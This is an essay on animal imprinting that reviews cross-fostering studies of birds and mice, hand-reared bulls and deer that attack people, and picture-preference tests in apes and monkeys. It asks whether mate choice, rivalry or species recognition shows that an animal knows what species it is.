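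Animals of different species can come to keep company just by living together. Ranchers sometimes pen young sheep and goats with cattle so that the animals will stay together on open range. *Bonding of Spanish kid goats to cattle and sheep* reports an experiment in which kids and lambs shared pens with heifers, and researchers then measured how close they stayed to the heifers at pasture. After 30 days, lambs that were about two and a half to three and a half months old stayed closer to the heifers than lambs of about seven weeks did. The older lambs had some previous experience of cattle, so age may not be the reason. After 60 days the difference was gone, and the kids had bonded with the heifers about as much as the lambs had. Even the youngest lambs were well past their first days of life, and all of them got used to the heifers without being isolated from their own species, since they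 had other lambs in the pen.

### Geese on the ground and in flight

Lorenz's hand-reared greylag geese switched company from one moment to the next. On land and water they were devoted to people and indifferent to other geese, and they followed Lorenz when he swam in the Danube. But when one flew off after another greylag, it stopped responding to people altogether.

Lorenz attributed the change to a pattern on the wings. A walking or swimming greylag will follow a leader with no special markings, so a person can take the leader's place. A greylag with folded wings is dull grey-brown all over, but its open wings show silvery-grey areas that look almost white from a distance and stand out against black. Lorenz believed that in flight, this pattern prompts the geese behind to follow. A person can't display it, so the hand-reared goose had no flying companion until another goose took off in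 front of it. He pointed to similar markings in many other social birds, including the white outer tail feathers of doves and tits, which are hidden until the bird flies.

Geese also stimulate each other to take off. Before flying, a greylag holds its neck upright and shakes its head and beak from side to side, which makes the others more likely to fly. Lorenz reported that large flocks take off much more often than small ones, and that a greylag kept away from other geese flies so little that it becomes noticeably fatter and weaker. A human companion may be able to lead a goose across a field, but not stimulate it to fly in this way.

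Lorenz's paper describes no test in which he covered or altered the wing pattern. His geese may also have followed other geese in the air because people couldn't fly. Later flights with aircraft make this more plausible. Why Evolution Is True's *Stunning footage of flying birds from a ultralight plane in the flock* (2018) quotes Christian Moullec, who wanted to reintroduce lesser white-fronted geese, a relative of the greylag, to Lapland. At first the birds would not follow him, but 33 later accompanied his ultralight aircraft on a five-week journey from northern Sweden to south-western Germany. An ultralight doesn't have a goose's wing pattern, though some of the birds may have been following the geese ahead of them rather than the aircraft.

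On one explanation, the goose in the air had a different leader to follow. On the other, it had in front of it a signal that no person could give. The goose could follow either one without any idea of what kind of animal it was, just as a lamb can graze beside heifers it is used to without any such idea.

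## Whom an adult courts

An adult animal may court a species it has had nothing to do with for most of its life. Lorenz had a pair of greylag geese hatch a Muscovy duck's eggs. The geese and the ducklings responded poorly to each other's signals, and the family broke up sooner than a family of either species normally would. From their seventh week, the young Muscovies ignored their foster parents and all other greylags. They kept company with one another and with other Muscovies, as normal Muscovies do. Ten months later the only male among them became sexually active. To Lorenz's surprise, he pursued greylags instead of Muscovies and tried to mate with them regardless of their sex.

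The Muscovy drake had sexually imprinted on geese, but at six months old he was living among other Muscovies and showed no sign that the geese had affected him. Lancaster University's *Sexual imprinting* lists this delay before behaviour changes as one difference from filial imprinting, which affects behaviour almost at once. The sensitive period for sexual imprinting also comes later and lasts longer. The learned preference is more general, often applying to all potential mates, whereas filial imprinting tends to settle on particular individuals. According to the same source, sexual imprinting is also more permanent, though experiments on zebra finches show that it can still change in adulthood.

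### Courting, preferring and pairing

An animal courts another when it displays to or tries to mate with it. It has a preference if it favours one kind when it could choose either. Pairing, in which two animals stay together to breed, also depends on which animals are available and whether the other animal accepts.

Lorenz describes a male bittern, a kind of heron, that still preferred his human keeper after years of breeding successfully with a female of his own species. Portielje, of the Amsterdam zoo, had raised the bird, who courted people when he matured. He refused the female at first but accepted her after the two had been alone together for a long time, and they reared several broods. Portielje still had to limit his visits, because whenever he appeared, the male drove the female off the nest, turned to Portielje and performed the ceremony with which bitterns change places on the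 eggs, inviting him to step in and sit. Someone who saw only the breeding record would have taken this bird for a normal male.

Confinement can produce the same result in mammals. In *Sexual imprinting and speciation between two Peromyscus species*, Delaney and Hoekstra caged male and female white-footed mice and cotton mice, two closely related North American species, in pairs for up to 60 days. Of 40 mixed pairs, 18 produced litters, and the mice showed no measurable tendency to mate with their own species. When they could choose between partners, both species strongly preferred their own. Offspring from a caged pair are therefore weak evidence of whom either parent would have chosen.

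Even in a choice test, the apparent preference can depend on which behavior is measured. Delaney and Hoekstra cite an experiment by ten Cate and Mug on female zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The females spent more time near Bengalese males, but they more often quivered their tails, a sign of readiness to mate, at zebra finch males, who sang more vigorously and more often. A researcher who measured only time would have concluded that the females preferred the foster species.

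People do not always end up with the partners they prefer either. *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences* reports that people attracted to the opposite sex imprint on the eye colour of their opposite-sex parent. Only attractive women had partners who matched this preference, presumably because they had more men to choose from.

### Zebra finches and the first courtship

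A male zebra finch courts a female by singing to her, so experimenters can put him with two females and count the song phrases he directs at each. Bischof and Clayton, in *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches*, moved zebra finch eggs to the nests of either Bengalese finches or other zebra finches, then isolated the young males at 40 days old. At 100 days, each male spent a week with a female of one species, three days alone, and a week with a female of the other species. After another week alone, he had three 20-minute tests, each with two unfamiliar females, one of each species.

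The Bengalese females in these tests had grown up with zebra finches and gave courtship displays to zebra finch males, so a male got a response from both females.

Males raised by zebra finches directed nearly all their song at zebra finches, whichever species of female they had lived with first. Among males raised by Bengalese finches, those that had lived with a Bengalese female first directed an average of only 15 per cent of their phrases at the zebra finch, compared with 48 per cent for those that had lived with a zebra finch first. Although that second average is close to half, eight of the ten males in the group had a clear preference, four for zebra finches and four for Bengalese finches.

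Bischof and Clayton explain this with a two-step account of sexual imprinting proposed earlier by Immelmann and colleagues and by Kruijt and Meeuwissen. In early life the male learns what his parents look like. When he first courts a female, he either confirms what he learned, which makes it hard to change, or replaces at least part of it. Both of their fostered groups spent a week with each species, so the difference came from which female the males met first, not from how long they spent with each. They caution that 60 days of isolation probably made the first female more important than she would be in an aviary, where a young male meets many females.

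Some of the variation began in the nest. Bischof and Clayton watched how another group of males raised by Bengalese finches behaved with their foster parents and siblings. In all four broods with more than one male, the brother that begged more from the foster parents, and got more food from them, later preferred Bengalese females more strongly. This supports ten Cate's earlier suggestion that foster parents' behaviour, and not just their appearance, affects the preference. Later behaviour mattered too, since males that sang more to the zebra finch during their first week with her went on to prefer zebra finches more strongly.

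The foster broods also contained varying numbers of zebra finch siblings. Earlier work by Kruijt suggested that siblings shift a male's preference back towards his own species. Bischof and Clayton found no such effect, even after correcting for the number of siblings in each brood. They may have isolated the males too soon to see it, because young finches interact more with their siblings once they no longer depend on their parents. Immelmann thought that siblings mattered little because a young finch forms an exceptionally strong emotional attachment to the birds that care for it, and therefore imprints on them.

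The males in Bischof and Clayton's second group had learned to court a kind of bird, not just the individual they knew. Their preferences between two familiar females closely matched their preferences between two unfamiliar ones. A male that preferred the Bengalese female he had lived with also preferred Bengalese females he had never met.

### Ducks that grow up in another duck's nest

Redheads, North American diving ducks, often lay their eggs in the nests of canvasbacks. Anderson reports in *Understanding Waterfowl* that canvasback hens were rearing about half of all redhead ducklings when the biologist Michael Sorenson studied them in the 1980s. One might expect a species that grows up like this to have evolved a way of recognising its own kind without learning from its parents.

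Sorenson, Hauber and Derrickson tested this by moving newly hatched male redheads into canvasback broods and male canvasbacks into redhead broods. *The kids aren't all right*, a post on the biologist's blog Denim and Tweed, describes how the researchers later gave the grown males access to females of both species. The males preferred the company of females of their foster species and directed almost all their neck-arching displays and courtship calls at them. Fostering affected redheads as much as canvasbacks. Many of the fostered males also paired with females of the foster species, so preference, courtship and pairing largely agreed in this experiment.

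In the wild, however, Anderson notes that hybrids between the two species are extremely rare, even though canvasbacks raise huge numbers of redheads, and says that something not yet understood must be responsible. The hens' choice of mates may explain it. The experiment moved only males, and a redhead drake can court canvasbacks all spring without being accepted.

Later learning may also bring the drakes back to their own species. Anderson mentions that Mark Mattson found in the 1970s that imprinting on sound is delayed in young redheads, which might leave them time to learn from other redheads. Redheads and canvasbacks also tend to use different waters in winter. If redheads resemble zebra finches, a drake that first courts another redhead might lose his preference for canvasbacks before he breeds. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would explain why hybrids are scarce outside the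 experiment despite the strong preferences found in it.

The sexes may also differ in what they learn. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* points out that in most duck species that breed in temperate regions, the males are away while the ducklings grow up. A male duckling in a foster brood therefore sees the foster mother every day, but a female never sees an adult male of the foster species and has no chance to imprint on one.

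Absent fathers can't be the whole explanation, because geese show a similar difference between the sexes and ganders help to raise the young. *Hybridization in geese* describes an experiment in which Fabricius put greylag eggs in the nests of Canada geese. The young greylags followed their foster parents to the wintering grounds. On their return, all 16 females paired with greylags, while five of the 19 males paired with Canada geese. Some males paired with a Canada goose after losing an earlier partner, so counting only first partners would have missed their preference.

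### Mice of two species

White-footed mice and cotton mice live in some of the same woods in the southern United States, and their hybrid young are healthy and fertile. But Delaney and Hoekstra found only five likely hybrids among 245 mice from areas where both species live. They suspected that the mice were choosing mates of their own species, and swapped whole litters between the species at birth to find out whether this preference was learned.

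The pups stayed with their foster parents until weaning at 23 days and then lived with mice of their own sex. As adults, each was tested in a row of three connected cages, with a possible mate of each species in the end cages. Electronic gates read a chip under each mouse's skin and let only the chooser pass between cages, so the animals could touch, fight, nest together and mate. The test lasted two nights.

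| Chooser | Share of time with the white-footed mouse, raised by own species | Share of time with the white-footed mouse, raised by the other species |
|---|---|---|
| White-footed females | 69% | 76% |
| White-footed males | 96% | 18% |
| Cotton mice of both sexes | 7% | 78% |

Being raised by the other species reversed the mate preferences of cotton mice of both sexes and of white-footed males, but had no significant effect on white-footed females. Cotton mice raised by unrelated cotton mice still preferred their own species, so the move itself did not cause the change. The chooser had mated with the animal it spent more time with in all 15 trials in which Delaney and Hoekstra could confirm that it had mated.

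Delaney and Hoekstra offer several explanations for the white-footed females' preference for their own species. It may be inborn. White-footed mice share much of their range with a third species, the deer mouse, with which they cannot produce viable young, so females that reliably avoided other species would have left more descendants. Alternatively, the females may have learned to prefer cotton mice but switched during the test, because the white-footed male courted them while the cotton male was hostile. They may also have imprinted on their brothers, who shared the foster nest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the females' constancy doesn't establish whether early experience shaped their preference.

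House mice raised by deer mice showed no sexual imprinting (Kirchhof-Glazier, 1979, *Absence of sexual imprinting in house mice cross-fostered to deermice*). But Delaney and Hoekstra cite evidence that house mice can imprint on their fathers when choosing between populations of their own species. Early experience may therefore influence which house mice a house mouse prefers but be unable to make it prefer deer mice.

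### Pairing among wild tits and flycatchers

A wild bird has to find a partner and be accepted, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter decides which partners an animal can meet. For *Mate choice and imprinting in birds studied by cross-fostering in the wild* (2002), Slagsvold, Hansen and colleagues moved eggs between the nests of small woodland birds in southern Norway. Blue tits raised great tits and pied flycatchers, great tits raised blue tits and pied flycatchers, and coal tits raised blue tits. In later years, they looked for the birds and recorded which had found a mate.

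| Species | Fostered birds that paired | Control birds that paired |
|---|---|---|
| Great tit | 27% of 11 | 95% of 20 |
| Blue tit | 100% of 17 | 100% of 11 |
| Pied flycatcher | 95% of 19 | 95% of 39 |

Only three of the 11 fostered great tits paired. The sample is small, but the difference from the controls is too large to dismiss. The researchers saw 12 per cent of the fostered great tits again the following year, and 13 per cent of the controls, so poor survival doesn't explain the difference.

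A great tit without a mate may have wanted a blue tit and failed to get one, or courted great tits that turned it down. *Sexual imprinting and the origin of obligate brood parasitism in birds*, which also studied great tits raised by blue tits, suggests that both happened. Some birds of each sex neither attracted nor accepted a mate of their own species. The fostered birds kept company with blue tits and gave blue tit alarm calls, which may have made them less attractive to other great tits. The effects of fostering were strongest in great tits that had blue tit siblings in the nest and weaker in those with great tit siblings. Siblings therefore seem to matter in great tits, although Bischof and Clayton could not detect their influence in zebra finches.

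The fostered blue tits all found mates, as did Portielje's bittern, but pairing success alone does not show which species a bird prefers. A blue tit that preferred great tits might still pair with a blue tit if no great tit accepted it.

The flycatchers may really have been unaffected. *Interspecific forced copulations* cites evidence that female mate choice in flycatchers of this genus is inborn and depends on genes on a sex chromosome. But that evidence covers only females, and the pairing figures don't separate the sexes.

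### A search image without a self-image

Sexual imprinting can work much like a search image, a learned pattern that an animal uses to find something, usually food. A young bird remembers features of those that raised it, and as an adult courts birds that have them. It needs a memory of others, the ability to compare a new bird with that memory, and a motive to court whatever matches, but it doesn't need any information about itself.

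A zebra finch is normally raised by zebra finches, so courting birds that resemble its parents leads it to its own species, whether or not it knows what species it is. When an experimenter has Bengalese finches raise the bird instead, the same process leads it to court Bengalese finches.

Animals also learn preferences for features that have nothing to do with species. *Heritability of and Early Environment Effects on Variation in Mating Preferences* finds very good evidence that birds and other animals imprint on colour forms within a species and on novel ornaments, as well as on foster species. When an experimenter attaches an ornament to a chick's parents, the chick does not inherit it and may never wear one. If the chick later prefers mates with the ornament, it is looking for something it saw on its parents.

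Smell can have a similar effect. In a follow-up experiment described in Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice*, Delaney gave some mouse parents orange-flavoured water and others garlic-flavoured water. Their young, especially the daughters, tended to prefer mates on their parents' diet. The effect was modest, but it shows that the learned feature can be as ordinary as a flavour in the water. Female cichlid fish also learn from the mother that brooded them whether to choose red or blue males.

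Among zebra finches and Bengalese finches, only males sing. *Sex differences in the development and expression of a preference* reports that females remember their father's song and prefer it to unfamiliar songs, even after they become independent. They can't have acquired this preference by listening to their own voices, though preferring a song is not the same as choosing a mate.

A fostered bird could also have a self-image, even one that conflicts with the search image, but its courtship is not evidence of a self-image.

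### Is mate choice the best evidence of species identity?

Many people would still look to mate choice to find out what an animal takes itself to be. Denim and Tweed's post suggests that redheads raised by canvasbacks "may not know what species they are". This reading has some appeal because mating with the wrong species may leave an animal with no surviving young, a much greater loss than an afternoon in the wrong company. If animals have evolved any sense of their own species, it ought to affect whom they court. Courtship preferences also extend to strangers, unlike a lamb's attachment to one keeper, so they look more like knowledge of a whole kind of animal.

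The evolutionary argument shows that an animal needs to find the right mate, but not that it must first work out its own species. Learned preferences help to keep cotton mice and white-footed mice apart in the wild, and a biologist may reasonably use them to explain why the two remain separate species. That explanation concerns which mice breed together, and it would hold whether or not any mouse represents itself as belonging to either species.

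Male white-footed mice raised by cotton mice spent most of their time with cotton mice, while females raised in the same way stayed with their own species. This difference is easier to explain if males and females learn about mates differently than if courtship reveals what an animal thinks it is. The second explanation would require brothers to think they were cotton mice and their sisters, raised in the same nest, to think they were not.

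The zebra finches raise a similar problem for the identity reading. Some males raised by Bengalese finches came to prefer zebra finches after a week with a zebra finch female. Other males spent the same length of time with a zebra finch female but had lived with a Bengalese female first, and they did not change their preference. The first result could be explained by saying that the birds discovered their true species, but that leaves unexplained why the second group did not. The two-step account explains the difference without assuming that either group discovered its species.

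Lorenz's Muscovy drake, like his jackdaw, kept company with one species and courted another. If courtship shows which species an animal thinks it belongs to, then the drake thought he was a goose the whole time, even though he lived among ducks.

The white-footed females and Fabricius's female greylags chose their own species despite being raised by another. An inborn attraction to certain features of males would lead to the same choice, and would require no more self-knowledge than a day-old chick's attraction to a head and neck. The females could also have learned from siblings or responded to the males that courted most vigorously.

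An animal might choose a mate by comparing it with its own smell, voice or colour, which biologists call self-referent matching. The phrase "like-self" learning, which Ducks Unlimited's *Nature or Nurture* uses for lesser snow geese, suggests this kind of matching. These geese come in a blue form and a white one. A blue gosling from a blue family usually chooses a blue partner, but it could be matching either its family or itself. A blue gosling from a white family can help distinguish the two. If it chooses a white partner, it has learned from its family, and "like-self" is the wrong name. If it chooses a blue one, its own colour may have guided it, but so may an inborn preference for blue.

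## Whom an animal fights as a rival

A rival is an animal that another treats as a competitor for mates, territory or rank. Two bulls that push head to head until one gives way are rivals. A cow that charges a person may not be treating the person as a rival, because animals also attack out of fear or to protect their young. Grandin (2006), in *Safe Handling of Large Animals (Cattle and Horses)*, warns people never to enter a small pen with a single frightened animal, which may charge them. She also reports that the gentlest cow on a ranch is sometimes one of the most aggressive when she has a newborn calf.

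Rivalry tends to begin at sexual maturity or flare up in the breeding season, and the animal often starts with a threat that its species uses on its own members. *A comparison of group housing and individual housing for dairy bulls* (Dahlgren, 2010) describes the bull's threat: he stands side-on with his back arched and his head down, and may then shake his head and paw the ground. Rivalry is also selective. An animal that attacks everything that comes near it is just aggressive, so a test of rivalry has to offer at least two kinds of opponent.

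The sex of the fighters is a less reliable sign. *Females Are More Aggressive Than Males towards Same- and Opposite-Sex Intruders* reports that female blue tits attacked both male and female decoys near the nest more intensely than males did. Blue tits compete hard for nest holes, and an intruder of either sex can take one.

Rivalry is a difficult case for anyone who doubts that hand-reared animals think they are human. A lamb can be attached to its keeper without counting her as a sheep. But a buck that challenges its keeper in autumn does seem to count the keeper as one of its own kind, at least in the sense that it appears to be competing for a position only another deer could want.

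### Tits with two sets of rivals

Rival imprinting is early learning that shapes which kind of animal a bird later fights as a competitor. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment in Norwegian woods, where Slagsvold, Hansen and colleagues moved eggs between the nests of great tits and blue tits. These two species do not normally treat each other as competitors for mates, but in *Rival imprinting* (2003), Hansen and Slagsvold reported that fostered tits defended their territories against the species that had raised them.

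Later tests measured how fostered and ordinary tits responded to intruders of each species. The fostered birds were as aggressive as ordinary birds towards their own species and more aggressive towards the foster species, so they treated both as rivals.

The same tests included the young of fostered birds that had paired with their own species. These young had parents that looked ordinary but were unusually hostile to the other species. The young still responded to both kinds of intruder as ordinary tits did, whereas copying their parents would have made them hostile to the other species too. Young tits therefore seem to learn whom to fight from their parents' appearance rather than from watching their parents fight, though a nestling inside a tree hole may not see many fights.

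Landys, Decenciere and colleagues placed decoys in the territories of breeding male blue tits to simulate intrusions (*Effects of cross-fostering on territorial aggression and plasma testosterone*). Males raised by another species responded strongly to decoys of both species, and responded more strongly overall than controls did. The researchers suggest that fostered males may recognise and deal with more competitors during the breeding season.

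This could raise a male's overall aggression in two ways. If ordinary males largely ignore the other species, a fostered male will have a higher total just because he responds to both decoys. Alternatively, constant quarrels with two species might make him fiercer towards all birds. The earlier tests favour the first, simpler explanation, since fostered birds were no fiercer than others towards their own species. Researchers could check this further with a decoy of an unrelated bird, which a male with two sets of rivals should ignore but a generally fiercer male should attack.

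Hormone measurements do not support the idea that fostered males are more aggressive in general. Landys and colleagues tested the "challenge hypothesis", which holds that fights over territory raise a male's testosterone and that testosterone in turn supports more fighting. Males with twice as many rivals should therefore have more testosterone. But fostered and control males had similar baseline levels, and testosterone fell sharply after half an hour of simulated intrusion.

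CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes fostered birds' aggression towards the foster species as misdirected, but that may be wrong for some birds. A male blue tit that courts great tits has good reason to drive away great tit males, because they compete with him for mates.

Whatever the reason, these males are hard to reconcile with the view that an animal fights only those it counts as its own kind. On that view, a fostered blue tit would have to count himself as both a blue tit and a great tit.

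### Rivalry between species in ordinary birds

Birds raised by their own species also fight other species. Berlusconi, Castiglione and colleagues played recorded songs to 101 territorial males of five tit species in northern Italy (*Heterospecific territorial defense in tit species varies according to breeding habitat overlap*, 2025). Male great tits, blue tits and marsh tits, which all live in broadleaf woodland there, responded more aggressively to each other's songs than to those of the two species that live among conifers. Fifteen males also heard the song of a chaffinch, which is not a tit, and none reacted to it as a territorial threat.

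*Recognizing interspecific dominance signals?* reports that blue tits treat great tits as competitors for nest holes and adjust their defence according to the size of the black stripe on the great tit's breast. A blue tit has good reason to fight a great tit that wants its hole, whatever species it takes the great tit to be.

The fostering results are harder to interpret because a bird might learn its rivals long after it has left the nest. Sedlácek, Cikánová and Fuchs, in *Heterospecific rival recognition in Black Redstart Phoenicurus ochruros*, note that birds can learn and remember the appearance and song of competing species. Fostered great tits spend much of their time with blue tits, so they have many chances to learn this way. Hansen, Johannessen and Slagsvold (2008), in *Imprinted species recognition lasts for life*, concluded that the effects of imprinting on wild great tits and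 blue tits are permanent. But a lifelong effect could begin in the nest and be strengthened by later company. To separate the effects of the nest from those of later company, an experimenter would have to keep fostered birds away from the foster species from the time they leave the nest until they hold a territory, which is difficult in a wood.

### Fighting hard and ranking low

Fostered tits fight more kinds of rival but do not win more fights. Hansen and Slagsvold (2004), in *Early learning affects social dominance*, studied great tits and blue tits competing for food in winter. After allowing for differences such as age, size and sex, they found that birds raised by the other species had become subordinate.

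This result is consistent with the fierce response to decoys. Dahlgren, drawing on work by Beilharz and Zeeb, distinguishes aggression, in which one animal drives another away, from dominance, in which one animal's mere presence holds another back. A dominant animal may rarely need to attack. The seasons also differed, since the decoys stood in breeding territories while the birds in the dominance study were competing for winter food.

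Fostered tits might rank low because they misread the threats of their own species, or because other birds do not take their threats seriously. Neither explanation requires the tits to be mistaken about what they are. Cattle that were never fostered can also rank low. In *Effects of group-rearing or partial isolation on later social behaviour of calves*, some calves spent eight months in pens from which they could see other calves but not mix with them, while others grew up in groups. When the researchers put them all together, almost every group-reared calf ranked above all the isolated ones. The order was much the same a year later, and body weight did not explain it. The isolated calves had watched cattle all their lives but lacked practice in mixing with them.

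### Hand-reared males that attack people

Farmers have long known that a bottle-fed male can become a dangerous adult. In The Western Producer's *Bottle-feeding can be dangerous* (2005), Murray Woodbury, of the University of Saskatchewan's veterinary college, says that bottle-raised deer kill North American farmers every year during the rut, the autumn mating season. A deer keeps attacking until its rival retreats, so a person who tires and then tries to run may die. Hand-raised male llamas can develop what Mondaq, a website of legal articles, calls "berserk male syndrome". When young, they stand very close to people, which owners tend to find endearing. At breeding age, they may charge from behind, or rear up screaming, spitting and biting.

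Dairy bulls are notorious for attacking people, and Grandin thinks this has much to do with how they grow up. People usually feed dairy bull calves from a bucket, whereas beef calves stay with their mothers. Dairy bulls are also a different breed and often larger, so a comparison within one breed is more informative. Edward Price and his colleagues compared Herefords, a beef breed, and found that bulls raised in groups were less likely to attack people than bulls fed from buckets in individual pens.

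Grandin reports from this work that three-quarters of the individually reared bulls threatened their handlers, but that there was only one attack among 1,000 bulls raised by their mothers. These figures are hard to compare because a threat is much milder than an attack and presumably more common. The two groups also differ in more than whether they have a mother, since bulls raised by their mothers have other cattle for company and are not fed by hand.

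Boivin, Lensink and colleagues (2003), in *Stockmanship and farm animal welfare*, make the related criticism that Price and Wallach's 1990 paper did not establish whether the isolated bulls became aggressive because of their relationship with people or because they had no other cattle to grow up with. The relationship may have taught the bulls to treat people as rivals, or growing up without other cattle may have kept them from learning how to behave in a contest with anybody.

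Natural Equine Essentials' *Behavioral Problems of Horses*, which also covers cattle, gives some support to the second possibility. It describes hand-reared bulls as more aggressive towards other bulls and suggests poor socialisation as a cause, but it gives no figures, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, hand-reared bulls either fight the species that raised them as well as their own, like the fostered blue tits, or are more aggressive in general.

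### Rivals or just no longer frightening

The simplest alternative explanation is that hand-reared males have lost their fear of people. If so, every mature buck is ready to fight during the rut, and most leave people alone only because they are afraid of them. Woodbury's advice fits this explanation well, since he prefers his livestock to be a little afraid of him, or at least respectful. A column for ranchers from North Dakota State University similarly warns that kindness and head-scratching make a bull more dangerous, but attributes this to the people who tend him becoming part of his pecking order.

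Several facts seem to support the view that the male attacks people as rivals. The attacks begin when he matures, and castrating him young makes them less likely. In *Preventing Bull Accidents*, Grandin notes that a bull gives a person the same broadside threat he would give another bull. Bottle-reared animals have also injured people they did not know, in legal cases on which Joe Stookey, an animal behaviour specialist quoted by The Western Producer, has advised.

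The lost-fear account can explain most of this. A male that no longer fears people should become dangerous at the age when bulls start fighting, and he should fight as bulls do. If he has stopped fearing people in general, he would be as likely to attack a stranger as his keeper. But the account doesn't explain why he would fight a person at all, since bulls don't fight everything they don't fear. Losing his fear would remove a restraint, but something about people must still provoke him.

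Taming does not always make an animal more dangerous. Boivin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people regularly and gently approached outdoor cattle for two weeks. Months later, these cattle showed no fear-driven aggression towards people, unlike cattle that nobody had handled. Taming therefore prevents attacks by frightened animals, even if it makes attacks by confident ones more likely. A farm that counted only injuries could easily miss the difference between these two kinds of attack.

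A better comparison is with bulls that are used to people but grow up with other bulls. Grandin reports that bull calves are less likely to attack people later on dairies that move them into group pens at about six weeks, after a short time alone. People feed these calves too, so if tameness alone made bulls dangerous, they should be as dangerous as bulls reared alone. Grandin also says that bulls reared with other cattle usually challenge other bulls. This suggests that early company affects whom a bull fights. But her evidence comes from practical experience, and a calf in a large group probably has less contact with people than a calf on its own, so it may also stay more afraid of them.

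An experiment could separate the accounts by raising some bulls alone and others in groups, and handling both groups until they let a person come equally close. Each mature bull would then meet a person and an unfamiliar bull, both behind a strong fence. If isolation had only removed the bulls' fear, the two groups should treat the person alike. But if the isolated bulls had learned to see people as rivals, they should threaten the person more, despite being no tamer. Boivin and colleagues noted in 2003 that very few experiments, even on dogs and horses, had measured social behaviour towards both people and the animal's own species.

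Some attacks fit neither account. Grandin warns against letting a calf push its forehead against a person in play, because the habit becomes dangerous when the calf grows up. A bull that learned to butt people as a game may keep doing it without seeing them as rivals. Grandin also reports that boars have attacked handlers who beat them.

### Who is the bull in this fight?

Grandin gives two explanations for the attacks that are easy to confuse. She writes that a bull raised alone "thinks he is a person", which would mean he is mistaken about himself. Elsewhere she writes that a bull may attack a person because he perceives the person as a herdmate. This would mean he is mistaken about the person, but he may still correctly see himself as a bull, or have no view of what he is.

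The way he fights fits the second description better. He threatens a person the way bulls threaten each other, and nothing in this suggests that he takes himself for a person. He could hardly have learned the broadside threat from people, who do not use it. He would presumably behave the same way if he had no idea what he was and had only learned to respond to people as he would have to other cattle.

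Stookey says that imprinting gives a young animal a concept of its own species' identity and helps a male determine who his rivals should be. The second claim does not depend on the first. As with courtship, a male needs only a memory of the animals around him when he was young, since he can later challenge others that match it.

Unlike a quarrel over a nest hole, a contest over rank requires the rivals to belong to the same group, but that group can include more than one species. A bull that has spent his life with people may fight them for rank because they are his only company, without supposing that he is a person or that they are bulls.

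## Telling one's own species apart from others

A bull that threatens people as he would other bulls may still be able to tell a person from a bull at a glance. To find out, researchers must test for species recognition, which means responding differently to one species than to others. The term covers three abilities that don't always go together. An animal discriminates between two species if it can detect a difference between them. It prefers one if it favours that species over the other, as in the courtship tests. It groups a species if it treats varied individuals as alike, including ones it has never seen.

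An animal could distinguish its own species from others, prefer it, and recognize its members despite differences in their appearance, all without counting itself as one of them. Similarly, a gardener may be able to tell an oak leaf from a beech leaf, like oaks better, and sort fallen leaves by species even though some are green, some are brown and some are half eaten, and nobody supposes that she counts herself as an oak.

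### A test for each ability

Researchers can test whether an animal tells faces apart by using its interest in anything new. *Human and Chimpanzee Face Recognition in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Martin-Malivel and Okada, 2007) describes an experiment in which Pascalis and Bachevalier let rhesus monkeys and people get used to one face and then showed it beside another. The monkeys looked longer at the new face when both faces were monkeys', but not when both were human. People did the reverse. Looking longer at the new face shows that the viewer noticed a difference, but looking equally at both is weaker evidence that the viewer missed it, because the viewer may have noticed and not cared.

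In a preference test, an animal that consistently chooses one species over another must be able to tell them apart, but an animal that chooses at random may also be able to. *Ecological approaches to species recognition in birds* (Göth and Hauber, 2004) gives an example from zebra finches. Females raised by their own fathers responded differently to the songs of normal males and those of males that had grown up alone, but females raised without any singing male did not. Nobody knew whether these females couldn't hear the difference or had no reason to favour either kind of song.

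Grouping is harder to test, because the animal has to match individuals that look different. Researchers at Kyoto University showed five adult chimpanzees a photograph of a face on a touchscreen, then replaced it with a choice of faces. On some trials the correct choice was the same photograph. On others it was a different photograph of the same species, and the chimpanzees got a piece of apple for choosing it. On these trials they were right 87 per cent of the time with human and chimpanzee faces, 82 per cent with baboons and capuchin monkeys, and only 58 per cent with gorillas and orangutans, which look more alike. Chance was 50 per cent.

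The chimpanzees sorted baboons from capuchins almost as well as they sorted chimpanzees from people, even though they were unfamiliar with baboons and capuchins and belonged to neither group. To sort pictures of chimpanzees, an animal has to notice what the pictures have in common with one another, but not what they have in common with itself. The researchers used only ten faces of each species in these comparisons and ran hundreds of trials, so the chimpanzees may have memorized some of the pairs instead of grouping the faces by species.

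### Apes that choose pictures of people

The picture studies most often cited as evidence of confused identity measured preference. Masayuki Tanaka showed five adult chimpanzees photographs of people, chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and monkeys, and let them touch whichever they liked. They touched the photographs of people most often. The strength of this preference did not depend on how closely the other species was related to chimpanzees.

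Tanaka later repeated the test with eight adults and three infants. The adults again preferred pictures of people, but the infants preferred pictures of chimpanzees or had no preference. Upbringing is the most obvious explanation, because people had raised most of the adults and the infants had been raised by their own mothers. But the adults were also much older, and the test included only three infants. A better comparison would include adults raised by their mothers and infants raised by people.

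Tanaka and Uchikoshi (2010), in *Visual preference in a human-reared agile gibbon (Hylobates agilis)*, gave the same kind of test to a male gibbon that people had raised from birth. He had lived with his biological family from the age of one. He got food whichever picture he touched, but like the adult chimpanzees, he touched pictures of people most.

The researchers then showed him pictures of nine gibbon species. At first he touched agile gibbons, his own species, more than white-handed gibbons. One and two years later, his choices had come to resemble those of chimpanzees, which touched white-handed gibbons most when shown the same pictures. Tanaka and Uchikoshi conclude that his preferences developed through social experience in infancy and were not genetically programmed.

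His preference for people supports this conclusion better than the later change in his choices does. If he was still living with agile gibbons, more time with them should have strengthened his original choice. The chimpanzees' choices suggest that the pictures of white-handed gibbons may simply have been more eye-catching, since a chimpanzee has no obvious social reason to favour one gibbon species over another. With only one gibbon in the study, it is hard to know whether his preference among gibbons had changed or he had just got used to the pictures.

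### Monkeys with an early leaning

Experiments on macaques, the group of monkeys that includes the rhesus, suggest a larger role for inborn preferences. In *Role of Some Physical Characteristics in Species Recognition by Pigtail Monkeys*, Fujita (1993) gave three adult pigtail macaques a lever that controlled a television. A monkey saw a picture for as long as it held the lever down, up to ten seconds. If it pressed again within ten seconds of letting go, it saw the same picture, and after a longer wait it saw a new one. It therefore had to see every picture once but could keep returning to those it liked.

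Two of the three monkeys preferred pictures of pigtail macaques to pictures of Japanese monkeys. They became less interested in pigtails when Fujita removed the head from the pictures, but their preference survived the removal of any single feature, so they evidently didn't rely on just one. The third monkey, which people had raised, pressed about equally for both species. Fujita mentions its upbringing and the poor quality of the television picture as possible reasons. This monkey may have been able to tell the species apart without preferring either.

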